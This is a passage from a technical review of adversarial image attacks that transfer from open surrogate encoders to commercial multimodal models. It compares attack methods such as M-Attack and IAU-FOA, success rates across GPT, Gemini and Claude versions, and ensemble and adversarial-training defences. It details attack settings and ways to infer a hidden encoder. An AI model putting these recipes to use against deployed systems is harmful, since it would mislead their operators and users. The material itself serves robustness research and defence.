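| 0.5 | 61% | 44% | 5.5% |
| 0.7 | 40% | 28% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 6% | 2% | 0.5% |

The success rates over 90% in the paper's title come from a smaller sample of 100 images and the 0.3 threshold. A stricter threshold can also change how attacks compare. AnyAttack, an older method, succeeded 42% of the time on GPT-4o at 0.3 but only 8% at 0.4, so most of its successes had barely passed.

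Targeted tests also understate the damage, because they count a vague description as a failure. When three older attacks failed on Gemini 2.0, 45% to 76% of its descriptions were vague, with words like "blurry" or "abstract". The figure was 6% to 21% for GPT-4o and 11% to 29% for Claude 3.5. Even failed attacks therefore often stopped Gemini from recognising what the image showed.

### From Bard to the GPT, Gemini and Claude models

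Dong and colleagues published the first such study in 2023, testing Google's chatbot Bard, the predecessor of Gemini. They used an ensemble of surrogates and searched for an image around which the surrogates' losses were flat. According to Li, Zhao and colleagues, the attack succeeded 22% of the time, and Bard rejected another 5% of the images.

When Li, Zhao and colleagues ran the same method as a targeted attack on newer models, it succeeded 9% of the time on GPT-4o, 5% on Claude 3.5 and 4% on Gemini 2.0. The three rates are similar, and large differences in the models' robustness appeared only with a stronger attack.

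That stronger attack is M-Attack, from the same paper. At each step, it crops a random region covering at least half of the image, enlarges it to full size, and moves its features towards those of the target picture. The surrogates were three CLIP models, ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-g/14. The attack ran for 300 steps with a perturbation budget of 16/255. On 100 images, its success rate was 95% on GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 and 78% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 37% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

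Models that reason at length before answering were no harder to fool. The attack success rate was 94% on OpenAI's o1, 81% on the reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash and 35% on the reasoning version of Claude 3.7. Li, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the reasoning happens only in text, and that each reasoning model may share its vision components with its non-reasoning counterpart.

This is plausible, but similar success rates are weak evidence for it, because two different encoders can be equally easy to fool. Checking whether the same images fool both models would be more informative. If the two versions of Claude 3.7 failed independently, about 13 of the 100 images would fool both (37% of 35%). If they shared an encoder, the number should be much closer to 35.

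### A ranking that reversed

Claude was still the hardest to fool in the next round of tests. M-Attack-V2, a follow-up attack from February 2026, raised the success rate from 8% to 30% on Claude 4.0, from 83% to 97% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 98% to 100% on GPT-5.

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports a different order on later models. Its attack, IAU-FOA, used five surrogates: three CLIP models, the encoder of InternVL3-1B, and DINOv2. The attack matches the altered image to the target picture as a whole and part by part, while varying brightness and colour balance. The researchers tested it on 1,000 image pairs, and GPT-4o judged the captions with a threshold of 0.5. They also ran older attacks with the same five surrogates.

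Every test in the table uses a budget of 16/255 and rates caption similarity. The first two rows come from Li, Zhao and colleagues, and the other three from Jia and colleagues.

| Attack | Surrogates | Similarity needed | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, 100 images | 3 CLIP | above 0.3 | GPT-4o 95%, GPT-4.5 95%, o1 94% | Gemini 2.0 Flash 78%, reasoning version 81% | Claude 3.5 29%, Claude 3.7 37%, reasoning version 35% |
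| M-Attack, 1,000 images | 3 CLIP | 0.5 | GPT-4o 61% | Gemini 2.0 44% | Claude 3.5 5.5% |
| M-Attack, rerun | 3 CLIP, InternVL3-1B, DINOv2 | 0.5 | GPT-5.4 22%, GPT-5.5 29% | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 31%, 3.5 Flash 31% | Sonnet 4.6 43%, Opus 4.8 54% |
| IAU-FOA | the same five | 0.5 | GPT-5.4 67%, GPT-5.5 70% | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 79%, 3.5 Flash 78% | Sonnet 4.6 74%, Opus 4.8 82% |
| IAU-FOA, August 2026 | the same five | 0.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna 56%, Terra 60%, Sol 61% | Gemini 3.7 Flash 81% | Opus 5 76% |

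The second and third rows are the fairest comparison over time because they use the same attack method, budget, threshold and number of images. M-Attack's success rate fell from 61% to between 22% and 29% on OpenAI's models and rose from 5.5% to between 43% and 54% on Anthropic's, so which company's models are hardest to fool can change over time.

Both the victim models and the surrogates changed between those rows. The added surrogates could explain the rise on Claude if Anthropic's newer encoders resemble InternVL's or DINOv2. They are less likely to explain the fall on GPT, though each one reduces the influence of the three CLIP models. It seems more likely that the companies changed the encoder or another part of their image processing. Running M-Attack on the newer models with only its original three surrogates would help to settle this.

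Zhao and colleagues made a similar comparison on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, where M-Attack succeeded 56% of the time and VCP-Attack 75%. These are averages over the three models, so they don't show which model resisted best.

Jia and colleagues chose some of their attack's settings by comparing success rates on the commercial models in the main test, which an attacker who never queries the victim couldn't do. The five models they added in August 2026 are therefore probably a cleaner test. The attack succeeded less often on GPT-5.6 and Opus 5 than on their predecessors, but slightly more often on Gemini 3.7 Flash than on 3.5 Flash.

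### Whether more surrogates narrow the gap

Li, Zhao and colleagues removed each of M-Attack's three surrogates in turn and repeated the attack on 100 images, with these success rates:

| Surrogates | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| Without ViT-B/32 | 91% | 81% | 3% |
| Without ViT-B/16 | 85% | 76% | 17% |
| Without ViT-g/14 | 66% | 39% | 17% |

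With two surrogates, the attack succeeded on average 81% of the time on GPT-4o and 12% on Claude 3.5. Adding the third surrogate raised both rates by 14 points, so the gap stayed at just under 70 points. Claude's protection shrank in relative terms, because the attack's success rate against it doubled.

In another of their tests, a more varied set of surrogates widened the gap. Using BLIP-2 as a surrogate instead of another CLIP model raised the success rate on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 but lowered it on Claude 3.5 from 17% to 4%.

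A much larger ensemble may have nearly closed the gap between Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o. With 12 CLIP-type encoders and the same budget, Chuan Liu and colleagues had succeeded 73% of the time on Claude 3.5 and 86% on GPT-4o. Their judge was lenient, but that can't explain much of the difference, because Li, Zhao and colleagues' most lenient keyword test still gave only 31% on Claude 3.5, compared with 82% on GPT-4o. The studies also used different target pictures and optimisation methods, so the extra surrogates may not account for all of the improvement. But the 12-encoder result shows that attacks built with CLIP-type encoders alone could succeed on Claude 3.5, so its resistance to three of them was poor evidence that its own encoder was unlike CLIP.

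Tests on open models also suggest that larger ensembles narrow such gaps. VCP-Attack used up to eight surrogates, all CLIP-type encoders, including two versions of SigLIP. Its success rate on seven open multimodal models ranged from 83% to 93% with four surrogates and from 90% to 97% with eight. Part of that narrowing occurs because success rates cannot exceed 100%.

Better attack methods can narrow the gap between commercial models without adding surrogates. With the same five surrogates, M-Attack succeeded 22% to 54% of the time on the six commercial models in Jia's main test, and IAU-FOA 67% to 82%. Varying the image's brightness and colour during the attack was particularly important. In a test on 100 pairs, this raised success from 50% to 81% on GPT-5.4, but only from 77% to 85% on Gemini 3.5 Flash. The weights given to the surrogates mattered less. Adjusting them during the attack raised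 average success across the six models from 80% to 86%, and random weights did about as well as equal ones.

The 100 pairs seem easier than the full set, because three attacks all did about 10 points better on them. Attacks can still be compared fairly within that test, but its rates can't be compared directly with those in the earlier table.

### Inferring a hidden encoder from success rates

An unusual encoder is one possible explanation when attacks built on CLIP fail on a commercial model. *On Evaluating the Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, by Li, Yang and colleagues, reports that its attack worked less well on commercial models than on open ones, and attributes this to possible differences in architecture. The attack used one surrogate, CLIP ViT-L/14, and a budget of 16/255. Because it was untargeted, they had GPT-4o score, out of 100, how similar the victim's caption was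 to captions of the original image.

Because their experiment included open models with known encoders, we can use it to check the inference.

| Victim | Encoder | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | SigLIP | 82 | 43 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | SigLIP | 80 | 30 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | SigLIP | 74 | 27 |
| InternVL3-8B | InternViT | 80 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | its own | 80 | 27 |
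| Claude 4.5 | undisclosed | 81 | 44 |
| GPT-5 | undisclosed | 84 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | undisclosed | 85 | 39 |

LLaVA-OneVision, whose encoder anyone can download, withstood the attack about as well as the commercial models. If its developers had kept the encoder secret, the same reasoning would have led us to think it was unusual. The three models with SigLIP also differ by 16 points under attack, while the three commercial models differ by 5. Each developer trained SigLIP further inside its own system, which may have made the encoders less alike. Even so, knowing a model's encoder family is little help in predicting its score, and knowing the score is little help in identifying the family.

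Two models with EVA-CLIP encoders differ even more. MiniGPT-4 fell from 64 to 16, while a version of BLIP-2 fell only from 77 to 56. Its developers had trained the encoder and the adapter (the part that connects the encoder to the language model) on captions from COCO, the dataset the attack used. MiniGPT-4's developers had trained only one layer between the encoder and the language model.

The effect of a large encoder might also be mistaken for the effect of an unlike one. In the InternVL3 family, models with a six-billion-parameter encoder resisted the attack better than those with a 300-million-parameter encoder. The size of the language model made little difference, since Qwen2.5-VL scored about the same under attack with 3 billion parameters as with 72 billion. A company that uses a very large encoder could therefore gain some protection even if the encoder belongs to a familiar family.

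#### Image handling

The data can't rule out image handling as the cause of the differences between companies. Jia and colleagues applied six simple or learned filters to their adversarial images and tested them on six commercial models. The average success rate was 86% without a filter, 80% after JPEG compression and about 60% after a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of the three-by-three block around it. In the August tests, the average rate on the three GPT-5.6 models was 22 points below the rate on Gemini 3.7 Flash, slightly less than the median filter's effect. An ordinary smoothing step in OpenAI's software could produce a gap of that size, whatever the encoder.

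Image handling might also explain why removing ViT-B/32 nearly ended M-Attack's success on Claude 3.5. This surrogate divides the image into the largest patches and gives the attack its coarser patterns. Li, Zhao and colleagues suggest that Claude responds more to consistent overall content, while GPT-4o and Gemini respond more to fine detail. But the ablation would give the same result if Anthropic's software blurred or rescaled the image, because fine patterns would fail and coarse ones would survive.

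#### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is easier to test for because it has a recognisable effect on a model's scores. Li, Yang and colleagues included two versions of LLaVA with adversarially trained encoders. Under attack, the caption scores of these versions fell only slightly, from 69 to 63 for one and from 69 to 67 for the other, but both scored well below ordinary models on unaltered images. GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 80 on unaltered images and lost about half of that under attack, so their developers are unlikely to have used adversarial training as strong as in those two versions of LLaVA. They may have used a milder form, and these scores are not evidence about earlier or later models, such as Claude 3.5 and GPT-5.6.

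#### Refusals

A refusal such as "I can't describe this image" makes the victim model look robust in a targeted test but fragile in an untargeted one. The targeted attack fails because the reply doesn't resemble the target picture. In the untargeted test, the victim's score drops because the reply doesn't resemble the original image either.

Claude 4.5 lost the least in the untargeted test. Its score fell 37 points on captions, compared with 42 for GPT-5 and 46 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 11 points on questions about images, compared with 19 and 22, though it had answered fewer of those questions correctly to begin with. This is some evidence that frequent refusals aren't the main explanation for Claude's good results in the targeted tests, because a model that refused often should have done badly in the untargeted one. It isn't conclusive, because the targeted tests in which Claude did best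 used earlier versions.

#### The judge

The choice of judge can largely be ruled out as the reason for the 2025 ranking, because Claude 3.5 was the hardest of the three models to fool at every similarity threshold and on every keyword test. The judge does affect how large Claude's advantage appears. At a threshold of 0.3, the attack succeeded between four and five times as often on GPT-4o as on Claude 3.5, and at 0.5, eleven times as often. The stricter threshold cannot explain the later reversal either, because it would lower the success rate on Claude, and that rate rose.

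#### A more direct test

Attackers could learn more about a hidden encoder by adding one candidate family at a time to a fixed set of surrogates. Attack success on a transformer victim jumped when Yang and colleagues added a transformer to their convolutional surrogates. A similar jump on a commercial model after adding a candidate such as SigLIP would suggest that its encoder is related to SigLIP. The attacker would also have to test the same set with an extra CLIP model instead of SigLIP, because any extra surrogate might help.

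The BLIP-2 experiment is the closest to such a test among these studies. The fall on Claude 3.5 is not evidence that its encoder resembled BLIP-2's, while the rise on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 is compatible with some resemblance. But the experiment tried only one alternative family and 100 images, so it can't identify any of the three encoders.

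## Systems that combine several unlike encoders or classifiers

If a system's owner can't be sure that one encoder is unlike every available surrogate, they can run several models on the same image. The protection this gives depends on how the system combines the models' outputs.

### Rules for combining outputs

In a majority vote, each classifier outputs a label and the system returns the most common one. A system can also average the classifiers' probabilities, choose one classifier at random for each image, or reject every image on which the classifiers disagree. Multi-encoder multimodal models usually join the encoders' features instead and pass them to one language model.

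The table gives the attacker's success rate against three models. It assumes that a transferred image fools each model with the same probability, that the models fail independently, and that every fooled model gives the same wrong answer.

| Rule | Models the attacker must fool | 10% each | 30% each | 70% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject unless all agree | all three | 0.1% | 2.7% | 34% |
| Majority vote | two | 2.8% | 22% | 78% |
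| Random choice | the one selected | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| Joined features, worst case | any one | 27% | 66% | 97% |

A vote helps the defender only if each model withstands more than half of the attacks, and it helps the attacker if each withstands less than half. Attacks with several surrogates already fool many open multimodal models more than 80% of the time, so they would fool a vote of three such models more often than they fool one. Real models also share some weaknesses. If all three always failed on the same images, every rule in the table would perform the same as a single model.

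Unlike voting, averaging the classifiers' probabilities lets one very confident model override two less confident ones. Suppose two classifiers assign 60% to the right answer and 40% to "ship", while a third, which the attack has fooled, assigns 99% to "ship". A majority vote returns the right answer by two to one. Averaging gives "ship" about 60%, so the attack succeeds by fooling only one of the three models.

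Rejecting images on which the models disagree is the hardest rule to beat, but it also rejects ordinary images. Three classifiers that are each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, agree on the right answer for only 86% of images. An attacker who just wants the system to stop working needs to fool only one classifier.

Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, rejected the vote for their own defence because an attacker can beat it without fooling every classifier, and the disagreement check because it hurts performance on ordinary images. They instead chose a classifier at random for each image. This rule is weak against an attacker who can try again, since an image that fools one classifier in three has a 33% chance of success on the first attempt and an 87% chance within five.

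Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, compared choosing at random among specialised classifiers with using a single classifier trained to resist all the attacks. They took four public classifiers as surrogates and trained four defending classifiers, each to resist images built on one of the surrogates. If the attacker and defender each chose among their four options as well as possible, the defender would be right 73% of the time. A single classifier trained on images from all four surrogates was right between 90% and 96% of the time, whichever surrogate the attacker used.

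### Training classifiers to differ

Early combined defences were ensembles of small image classifiers trained to be unlike one another. Two papers from 2019 defined "unlike" differently.

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, wanted the networks to agree on the right label but disagree about the wrong ones. They averaged the networks' outputs and trained all of them together on

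loss = Σ (each network's ordinary loss) − α · H − β · log D

D measures diversity. For each image, the probabilities that a network gives to the wrong labels are scaled into a vector of length 1, and D is the squared volume that the networks' vectors span. For two networks, D is 1 − c², where c is the cosine between the vectors, so it reaches its maximum of 1 when the networks give probability to entirely different wrong labels. H is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and it rewards the networks for leaving some probability on the wrong labels. Pang and colleagues prove that D has no effect without H, because the networks can then minimise the loss by giving the right label all the probability. With ten labels and three networks, the ideal solution is for each network to put its remaining probability on its own three of the nine wrong labels.

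On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of three small networks trained this way correctly classified 48% of images under a common white-box attack with a budget of about 2.5/255, compared with 23% for an ordinary ensemble. At twice that budget, the figures were 30% and 7%. The ensemble's error on unaltered images fell slightly, from 6.8% to 6.6%, although each network became less accurate by itself.

To test transfer, Pang and colleagues built adversarial images on one member of the ensemble and tried them on the other members. The images fooled them less often than before, which shows that the members had become less alike. The test doesn't measure whether the whole system resists black-box attacks better, because an outside attacker would use other surrogates and would have to change the average of all three outputs. The objective also controls which wrong labels the networks prefer only on training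 images, and in principle the same pattern can still lower two networks' confidence in the right label even if they prefer different wrong ones.

Kariyappa and Qureshi worked on that response directly. They added a penalty for aligned gradients to the average loss of the networks:

loss = average ordinary loss + λ · log Σ exp(cos(g_a, g_b))

g_a and g_b are the gradients of two networks, and the sum runs over every pair. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a smooth approximation of the largest cosine, so the penalty falls mainly on the pair with the most similar gradients. The paper sets λ to 0.5.

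They also ran a true black-box test, in which the defender had five networks and the attacker had five separately trained surrogates with the same architectures and training data. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under the most damaging of five attacks, first for ordinary ensembles and then for ensembles with the gradient penalty. A budget of 0.03 of the pixel range is close to 8/255.

| Five networks | Unaltered images | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.09 |
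|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 89% → 84% | 9% → 50% | 3% → 12% |
| Small convolutional network | 85% → 82% | 9% → 35% | 3% → 6% |
| Mixture of architectures | 90% → 88% | 11% → 42% | 3% → 7% |

The gains at the smaller budget were large, at 26 to 41 points, but most of the protection disappeared when the attacker could make changes three times as big. Mixing architectures hardly helped without the penalty, with 11% of attacked images classified correctly by the unpenalised mixture and 9% by the unpenalised ResNets. The attacker's surrogates used the same mix of architectures, so the variety was no obstacle.

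A simpler defence did better in the same experiment. Kariyappa and Qureshi trained another set of ensembles on adversarial images built in advance on a fixed, separately trained model. The ResNet ensembles trained this way classified 66% of attacked images correctly at the smaller budget, against 50% with the gradient penalty, and lost one point of accuracy on unaltered images instead of five. Using both methods raised accuracy under attack to 71%.

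### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Those tests used attacks that were not designed for the defence being tested. Kariyappa and Qureshi, for example, left open whether an ensemble trained for diversity would also make a better surrogate.

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) examined three combined defences, two of which were built from parts meant to cover each other's weaknesses. Attacks designed for each combination defeated all three with small changes to the image, and the combinations were not much harder to beat than their separate parts.

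*ATHENA* (2020) takes the opposite view and argues that a strong defence requires a diverse set of weak ones. It tested ensembles of two to 14 defences, drawn at random from a library of 22. Under one attack, the error rate of the worst ensemble fell from 50% to 26%. The two findings are partly compatible, because adding defences can reduce errors on a given set of adversarial images while leaving other images, within the same perturbation budget, that fool the whole combination. Finding those images would require an attack aimed at the combination.

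*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) tested Pang's method, among other defences, with white-box attacks. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020), those attacks ran for more steps than Pang's own and showed that the ensemble was less robust than its developers had reported. The reported robustness had therefore depended partly on attacks that stopped too early.

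*Beware the Black-Box* tested the same method and eight other defences against an attacker who has no access to the weights but has some or all of the training images. The attacker submits these images to the defended system and trains a new model, the surrogate, on its answers. This trains the surrogate to resemble the victim, whereas earlier transfer experiments relied on surrogates that happened to resemble it. Diversity among the defender's networks does not prevent the copying, because the surrogate learns from the system's combined answer.

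On CIFAR-10, Pang's ensemble did slightly worse than a single undefended network, although it was slightly more accurate on unaltered images. Mahmood and colleagues had no explanation for this. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the ensemble did about the same as the undefended network. Even when the attacker trained a surrogate on the original labels, without querying the system, the ensemble's gain over an undefended network was still below 25 points on both datasets.

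BUZz, the strongest of the nine defences, uses several classifiers, each of which applies its own secret transformation to the image. It flags the image as adversarial unless all the classifiers agree. With eight classifiers, it recognised 67 percentage points more of the attacked CIFAR-10 images than an undefended network did, but it lost 17 points of accuracy on unaltered images. Flagged images also give the attacker no labels for training the surrogate. The undefended network had neither the secret transformations nor the agreement check, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

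### A transformer beside a convolutional network

Training networks to differ may be unnecessary if some kinds of model already fail on different images. Mahmood and colleagues paired a large vision transformer with a Big Transfer (BiT) model, a large convolutional network. Both had learned from ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, before further training on the dataset used in the experiment. The table gives the share of adversarial images built on one model that also fooled the other, for the most successful of three attacks.

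| Dataset and budget | From transformer to BiT | From BiT to transformer |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 45% | 14% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 50% | 26% |
| ImageNet, 16/255 | 26% | 14% |

Adversarial images usually transferred much better between models of the same type. On ImageNet, 89% of the images built on a smaller transformer fooled a larger one, and 87% of those built on one ResNet fooled another. The paired models had both learned from ImageNet-21K, so shared training data evidently didn't guarantee shared weaknesses.

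Network type may not be the only reason for low transfer, though. Images that fooled a large transformer 89% of the time fooled a version of it with a larger input (512 pixels wide instead of 224) only 40% of the time. Mahmood and colleagues used the 512-pixel version in their ImageNet pair, so input resolution may account for some of the low transfer in the last row of the table. Transfer between models of the same type wasn't always high either, since images passed between two BiT models on ImageNet worked only 25% to 28% of the time.

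#### When the attacker has both sets of weights

When attacks transfer poorly, choosing between two models at random appears to help. Suppose an attacker builds images on the ImageNet transformer that always fool it and fool the BiT model 26% of the time. If the system picks one of the two models at random, the attack succeeds 63% of the time, so the pair seems to be right on 37% of images, while the transformer alone would be right on none.

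Mahmood and colleagues point out that this reasoning wrongly assumes the attacker will use only one of the models. Their attack uses a weighted sum of both models' gradients, with the transformer's gradient multiplied by a map of where its attention falls in the image. When the defence chose between the two models at random, the attack succeeded 74% of the time on CIFAR-10, 84% on CIFAR-100 and 92% on ImageNet. The pair's accuracy on ImageNet, which had appeared to be 37%, fell to 8%.

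This ensemble attack uses the defender's own models as surrogates, so white-box access is the limiting case of an attacker collecting better surrogates. The ensemble may at first contain only models distantly related to the victim, then models from the same family, and finally the victim itself. Low transfer between two models means that an image optimised for one usually fails to fool the other, but a different image within the perturbation budget can still fool both.

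A defender who builds a system from public encoders may already be close to this limit, because an attacker can download the same encoders and attack them together, even if the rest of the system is secret.

#### The black-box gain

The pair did much better against attackers without the weights. Mahmood and colleagues first used RayS, an attack that finds an adversarial image by querying the system, and allowed it up to 10,000 queries per image. They report that the pair's accuracy under attack was 67 percentage points higher than a single model's on CIFAR-10, 73 points higher on CIFAR-100 and 32 points higher on ImageNet. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed high, at 98%, 93% and 85% respectively.

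Some of that gain probably comes from the random selection rather than the difference between the models. RayS searches for the boundary where the system's answer changes, and that boundary seems to move if the system switches between two models from one query to the next. *Beware the Black-Box* excluded attacks of this kind because even a small amount of random noise can defeat them. Random selection between two similar transformers would have been a useful comparison.

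The second test, on CIFAR-10, is closer to a transferred attack. The attacker had all the training images, labelled them by querying the pair, and trained a small transformer on the labels. The pair had 57% accuracy on adversarial images made with this surrogate, 26 points more than a single model.

Here too the attacker had only one surrogate. Mahmood's black-box tests don't cover the obvious next step, a surrogate ensemble containing a public transformer and a public BiT model, both with weights different from the defender's. An attacker with that ensemble would have more to work with than the one who gained little against the pair, but less than the one who broke it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggests that the ensemble would weaken the pair's defence, since adding one transformer to their convolutional surrogates removed most of a held-out transformer's protection.

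### Several encoders feeding one language model

Multimodal models with several encoders lack the protection of a vote. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) built versions of LLaVA with two encoders, each with its own projection layer, and attacked the complete systems. The encoders are those from the transfer matrix discussed earlier, all adversarially trained except CLIP. The scores are CIDEr on COCO.

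| Encoders | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 126.5 | 20.6 | 12.4 | 8.4 |
| FARE | 117.9 | 69.6 | 61.1 | 46.7 |
| AdvXL-G | 110.4 | 102.4 | 93.2 | 75.6 |
| AdvXL-G and CLIP | 125.9 | 26.3 | 18.1 | 10.9 |
| AdvXL-G and FARE | 116.8 | 72.4 | 64.8 | 49.3 |
| AdvXL-G and AdvXL-H | 108.9 | 102.2 | 94.4 | 77.1 |

At a perturbation size of 4/255, LLaVA scored 93.2 with AdvXL-G alone. Adding CLIP reduced the score to 18.1, only about 6 points above CLIP alone. Adding FARE instead reduced it to 64.8, just above FARE alone. Adding a second strong encoder left the score almost unchanged, at 94.4. Malik and colleagues conclude that a multi-encoder system is about as robust as its weakest encoder, and that a single strong encoder is the better choice.

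The figures fit that conclusion closely, but they don't show why it holds. Corrupted CLIP features might outweigh correct features from AdvXL-G, or the language model may have learned to rely mostly on CLIP, whose features are more useful on unaltered images. The scores without an attack support the second explanation, because the system with both encoders scored almost the same as CLIP alone. If that explanation is right, AdvXL-G contributed little even before the attack. One could test this by removing each encoder's features in turn and measuring how much the captions change.

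If the language model relies on CLIP only because nothing in its training discouraged this, then training it on images that corrupt one encoder's features at a time might teach it to use the others. If it cannot distinguish corrupt features from intact ones, the system would need a different rule for combining them.

The attack in this table was also weaker than the two-stage attack in Malik and colleagues' main tests, under which AdvXL-G alone scored 76.6 at 4/255 instead of 93.2. All the systems were tested with the same attack, so the comparison between them is still fair, but the absolute scores are too favourable.

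Above all, these are white-box results. The attacker had the weights of both encoders, the projection layers and the language model, and could direct the whole budget at the weaker encoder. The scores don't measure transfer from outside surrogates to a multi-encoder system, which could give different results. An attacker whose surrogates resemble neither encoder might fail to fool either one, but an attacker with CLIP surrogates would probably do more damage to the system with AdvXL-G and CLIP than to one with AdvXL-G alone, since images built on CLIP had almost no effect on AdvXL-G by itself.

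A proper transfer test would use the same held-out surrogates to attack each encoder alone and the combination, and would vary how many surrogates resemble each encoder. The combination is a real defence only if attackers need surrogates resembling every one of its encoders to break it.

Choosing one encoder at random for each image would avoid mixing good and corrupted features, but the system would need a projection layer for every encoder and a language model that could work with any of them. Based on the classifier experiments, an attack's success rate should be the average of its rates on the separate encoders. Adding CLIP to AdvXL-G would then still make the system more vulnerable to attacks made with CLIP surrogates, but only on the images that CLIP processed.

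### Training against the likely surrogates

Sitawarin and colleagues' method, PubDef, assumes that attackers will use public models as surrogates, which the defender can also download. The defender builds adversarial images on a few of these models and trains a single model to classify those images correctly. This resembles the training on prepared images that outperformed the gradient penalty in Kariyappa and Qureshi's experiment, except that the defender chooses the surrogates carefully.

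The researchers found that how a surrogate was trained mattered more than its architecture, so they sorted public models into four groups: ordinary models, two kinds of adversarially trained models, and models trained to handle natural corruptions such as blur. On CIFAR-10 they used one surrogate from each group. Leaving out the group trained for natural corruptions lowered accuracy under attack by 32 points, and leaving out one of the adversarially trained groups lowered it by 28. Training on all 24 models instead of four raised it by only about a point.

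The test combined 24 public models with 11 attack methods, and only the most damaging of the 264 combinations counted. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images, then accuracy under that attack. DVERGE, like TRS, trains diverse ensembles, and each is combined here with adversarial training.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% / 0% | 82% / 0% | 80% / 0% |
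| Adversarial training | 85% / 69% | 69% / 33% | 63% / 36% |
| DVERGE | 88% / 60% | 6% / 2% | not tested |
| TRS | 87% / 67% | 64% / 39% | not tested |
| PubDef | 96% / 89% | 76% / 51% | 79% / 63% |

On CIFAR-10, the two diverse ensembles, TRS and DVERGE, did slightly worse under attack than a single adversarially trained model. On CIFAR-100, TRS did 6 points better than the single model, while DVERGE failed to train properly. Diversity therefore added little or no consistent benefit once adversarial training was in place. PubDef, which uses a single network, outperformed all of them on every dataset.

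Most of the 264 attacks used surrogates or methods that PubDef had not trained on. These attacks reduced its accuracy by less than 2 points on the two CIFAR datasets and by about 8 points on ImageNet. The most damaging attack on ImageNet still came from a related surrogate, a public ResNet-50 with the same architecture as the defended model.

Sitawarin and colleagues also tried ensemble attacks on CIFAR-10, each using four surrogates, one from each group. The strongest ensemble left PubDef with 92% accuracy, while the strongest single surrogate left it with 89%. So adding surrogates didn't help the attacker, although it does in most experiments that vary ensemble size. The researchers tested only three ensembles, all of which averaged the surrogates' raw outputs, and left more sophisticated ensemble attacks for later work. The result therefore doesn't show that PubDef would hold against methods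 that reduce conflict between surrogates.

An attacker with access to PubDef's weights reduced its accuracy to 0%, so the model is not robust in general. Its 89% accuracy on transferred images comes almost entirely from being unlike the public surrogates in the ways that matter to an attack, which makes it perhaps the clearest example of defence by difference. It also shows how much such a defence depends on secrecy. PubDef assumes that the attacker neither trains a private surrogate nor queries the system freely. With 1,000 queries per image, a standard attack left PubDef with 9% accuracy and the adversarially trained model with 67%. Adding random noise to the inputs raised both to about 80%.

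These experiments used classifiers, and the public models performed the same task as the victim model. Applying the method to a multimodal model would mean training its encoder on adversarial images crafted against CLIP, SigLIP and other public encoders. Results with FARE as a surrogate suggest that these public encoders should include adversarially trained ones.

### Costs in accuracy and computation

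PubDef lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, 5 on CIFAR-100 and 2 on ImageNet. Adversarial training lowered it by 11 to 17 points. PubDef also trains faster, because the defender can build the adversarial images once, in advance. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that 50 epochs (passes through the data) of PubDef training take about as long as 26 epochs of adversarial training.

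A diverse ensemble needs more computation than a single network even after training, because the system must run every network on every image. Pang's diversity term added only about 10% to the training time of five networks. Kariyappa and Qureshi's gradient penalty lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.5 to 5 percentage points. Sitawarin and colleagues could not train TRS or DVERGE on ImageNet, because those methods combine several networks with adversarial training and so required too much computation.

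The owner of a multimodal model can avoid the expense of adversarial training by using an encoder that someone else has already trained that way. One such encoder, AdvXL-G, is much larger than CLIP ViT-L/14, with about a billion parameters compared with 304 million. LLaVA is also less accurate on unaltered images with AdvXL-G than with CLIP, and some natural changes to the image affect it more. As fog increased from the mildest to the most severe level, LLaVA's caption score fell by 57% with AdvXL-G and by 14% with CLIP. With random noise and JPEG compression, AdvXL-G performed better than CLIP.

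In return, the owner gets protection that doesn't depend on secrecy. Malik and colleagues tried to make LLaVA produce each of three chosen sentences, using white-box attacks on 25 images per sentence. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, the attacks succeeded every time with CLIP as the encoder, 12% of the time with FARE, and never with AdvXL-G. Adding CLIP beside AdvXL-G recovered nearly all of the lost caption quality on unaltered images, but the combination lost most of the protection in untargeted tests.
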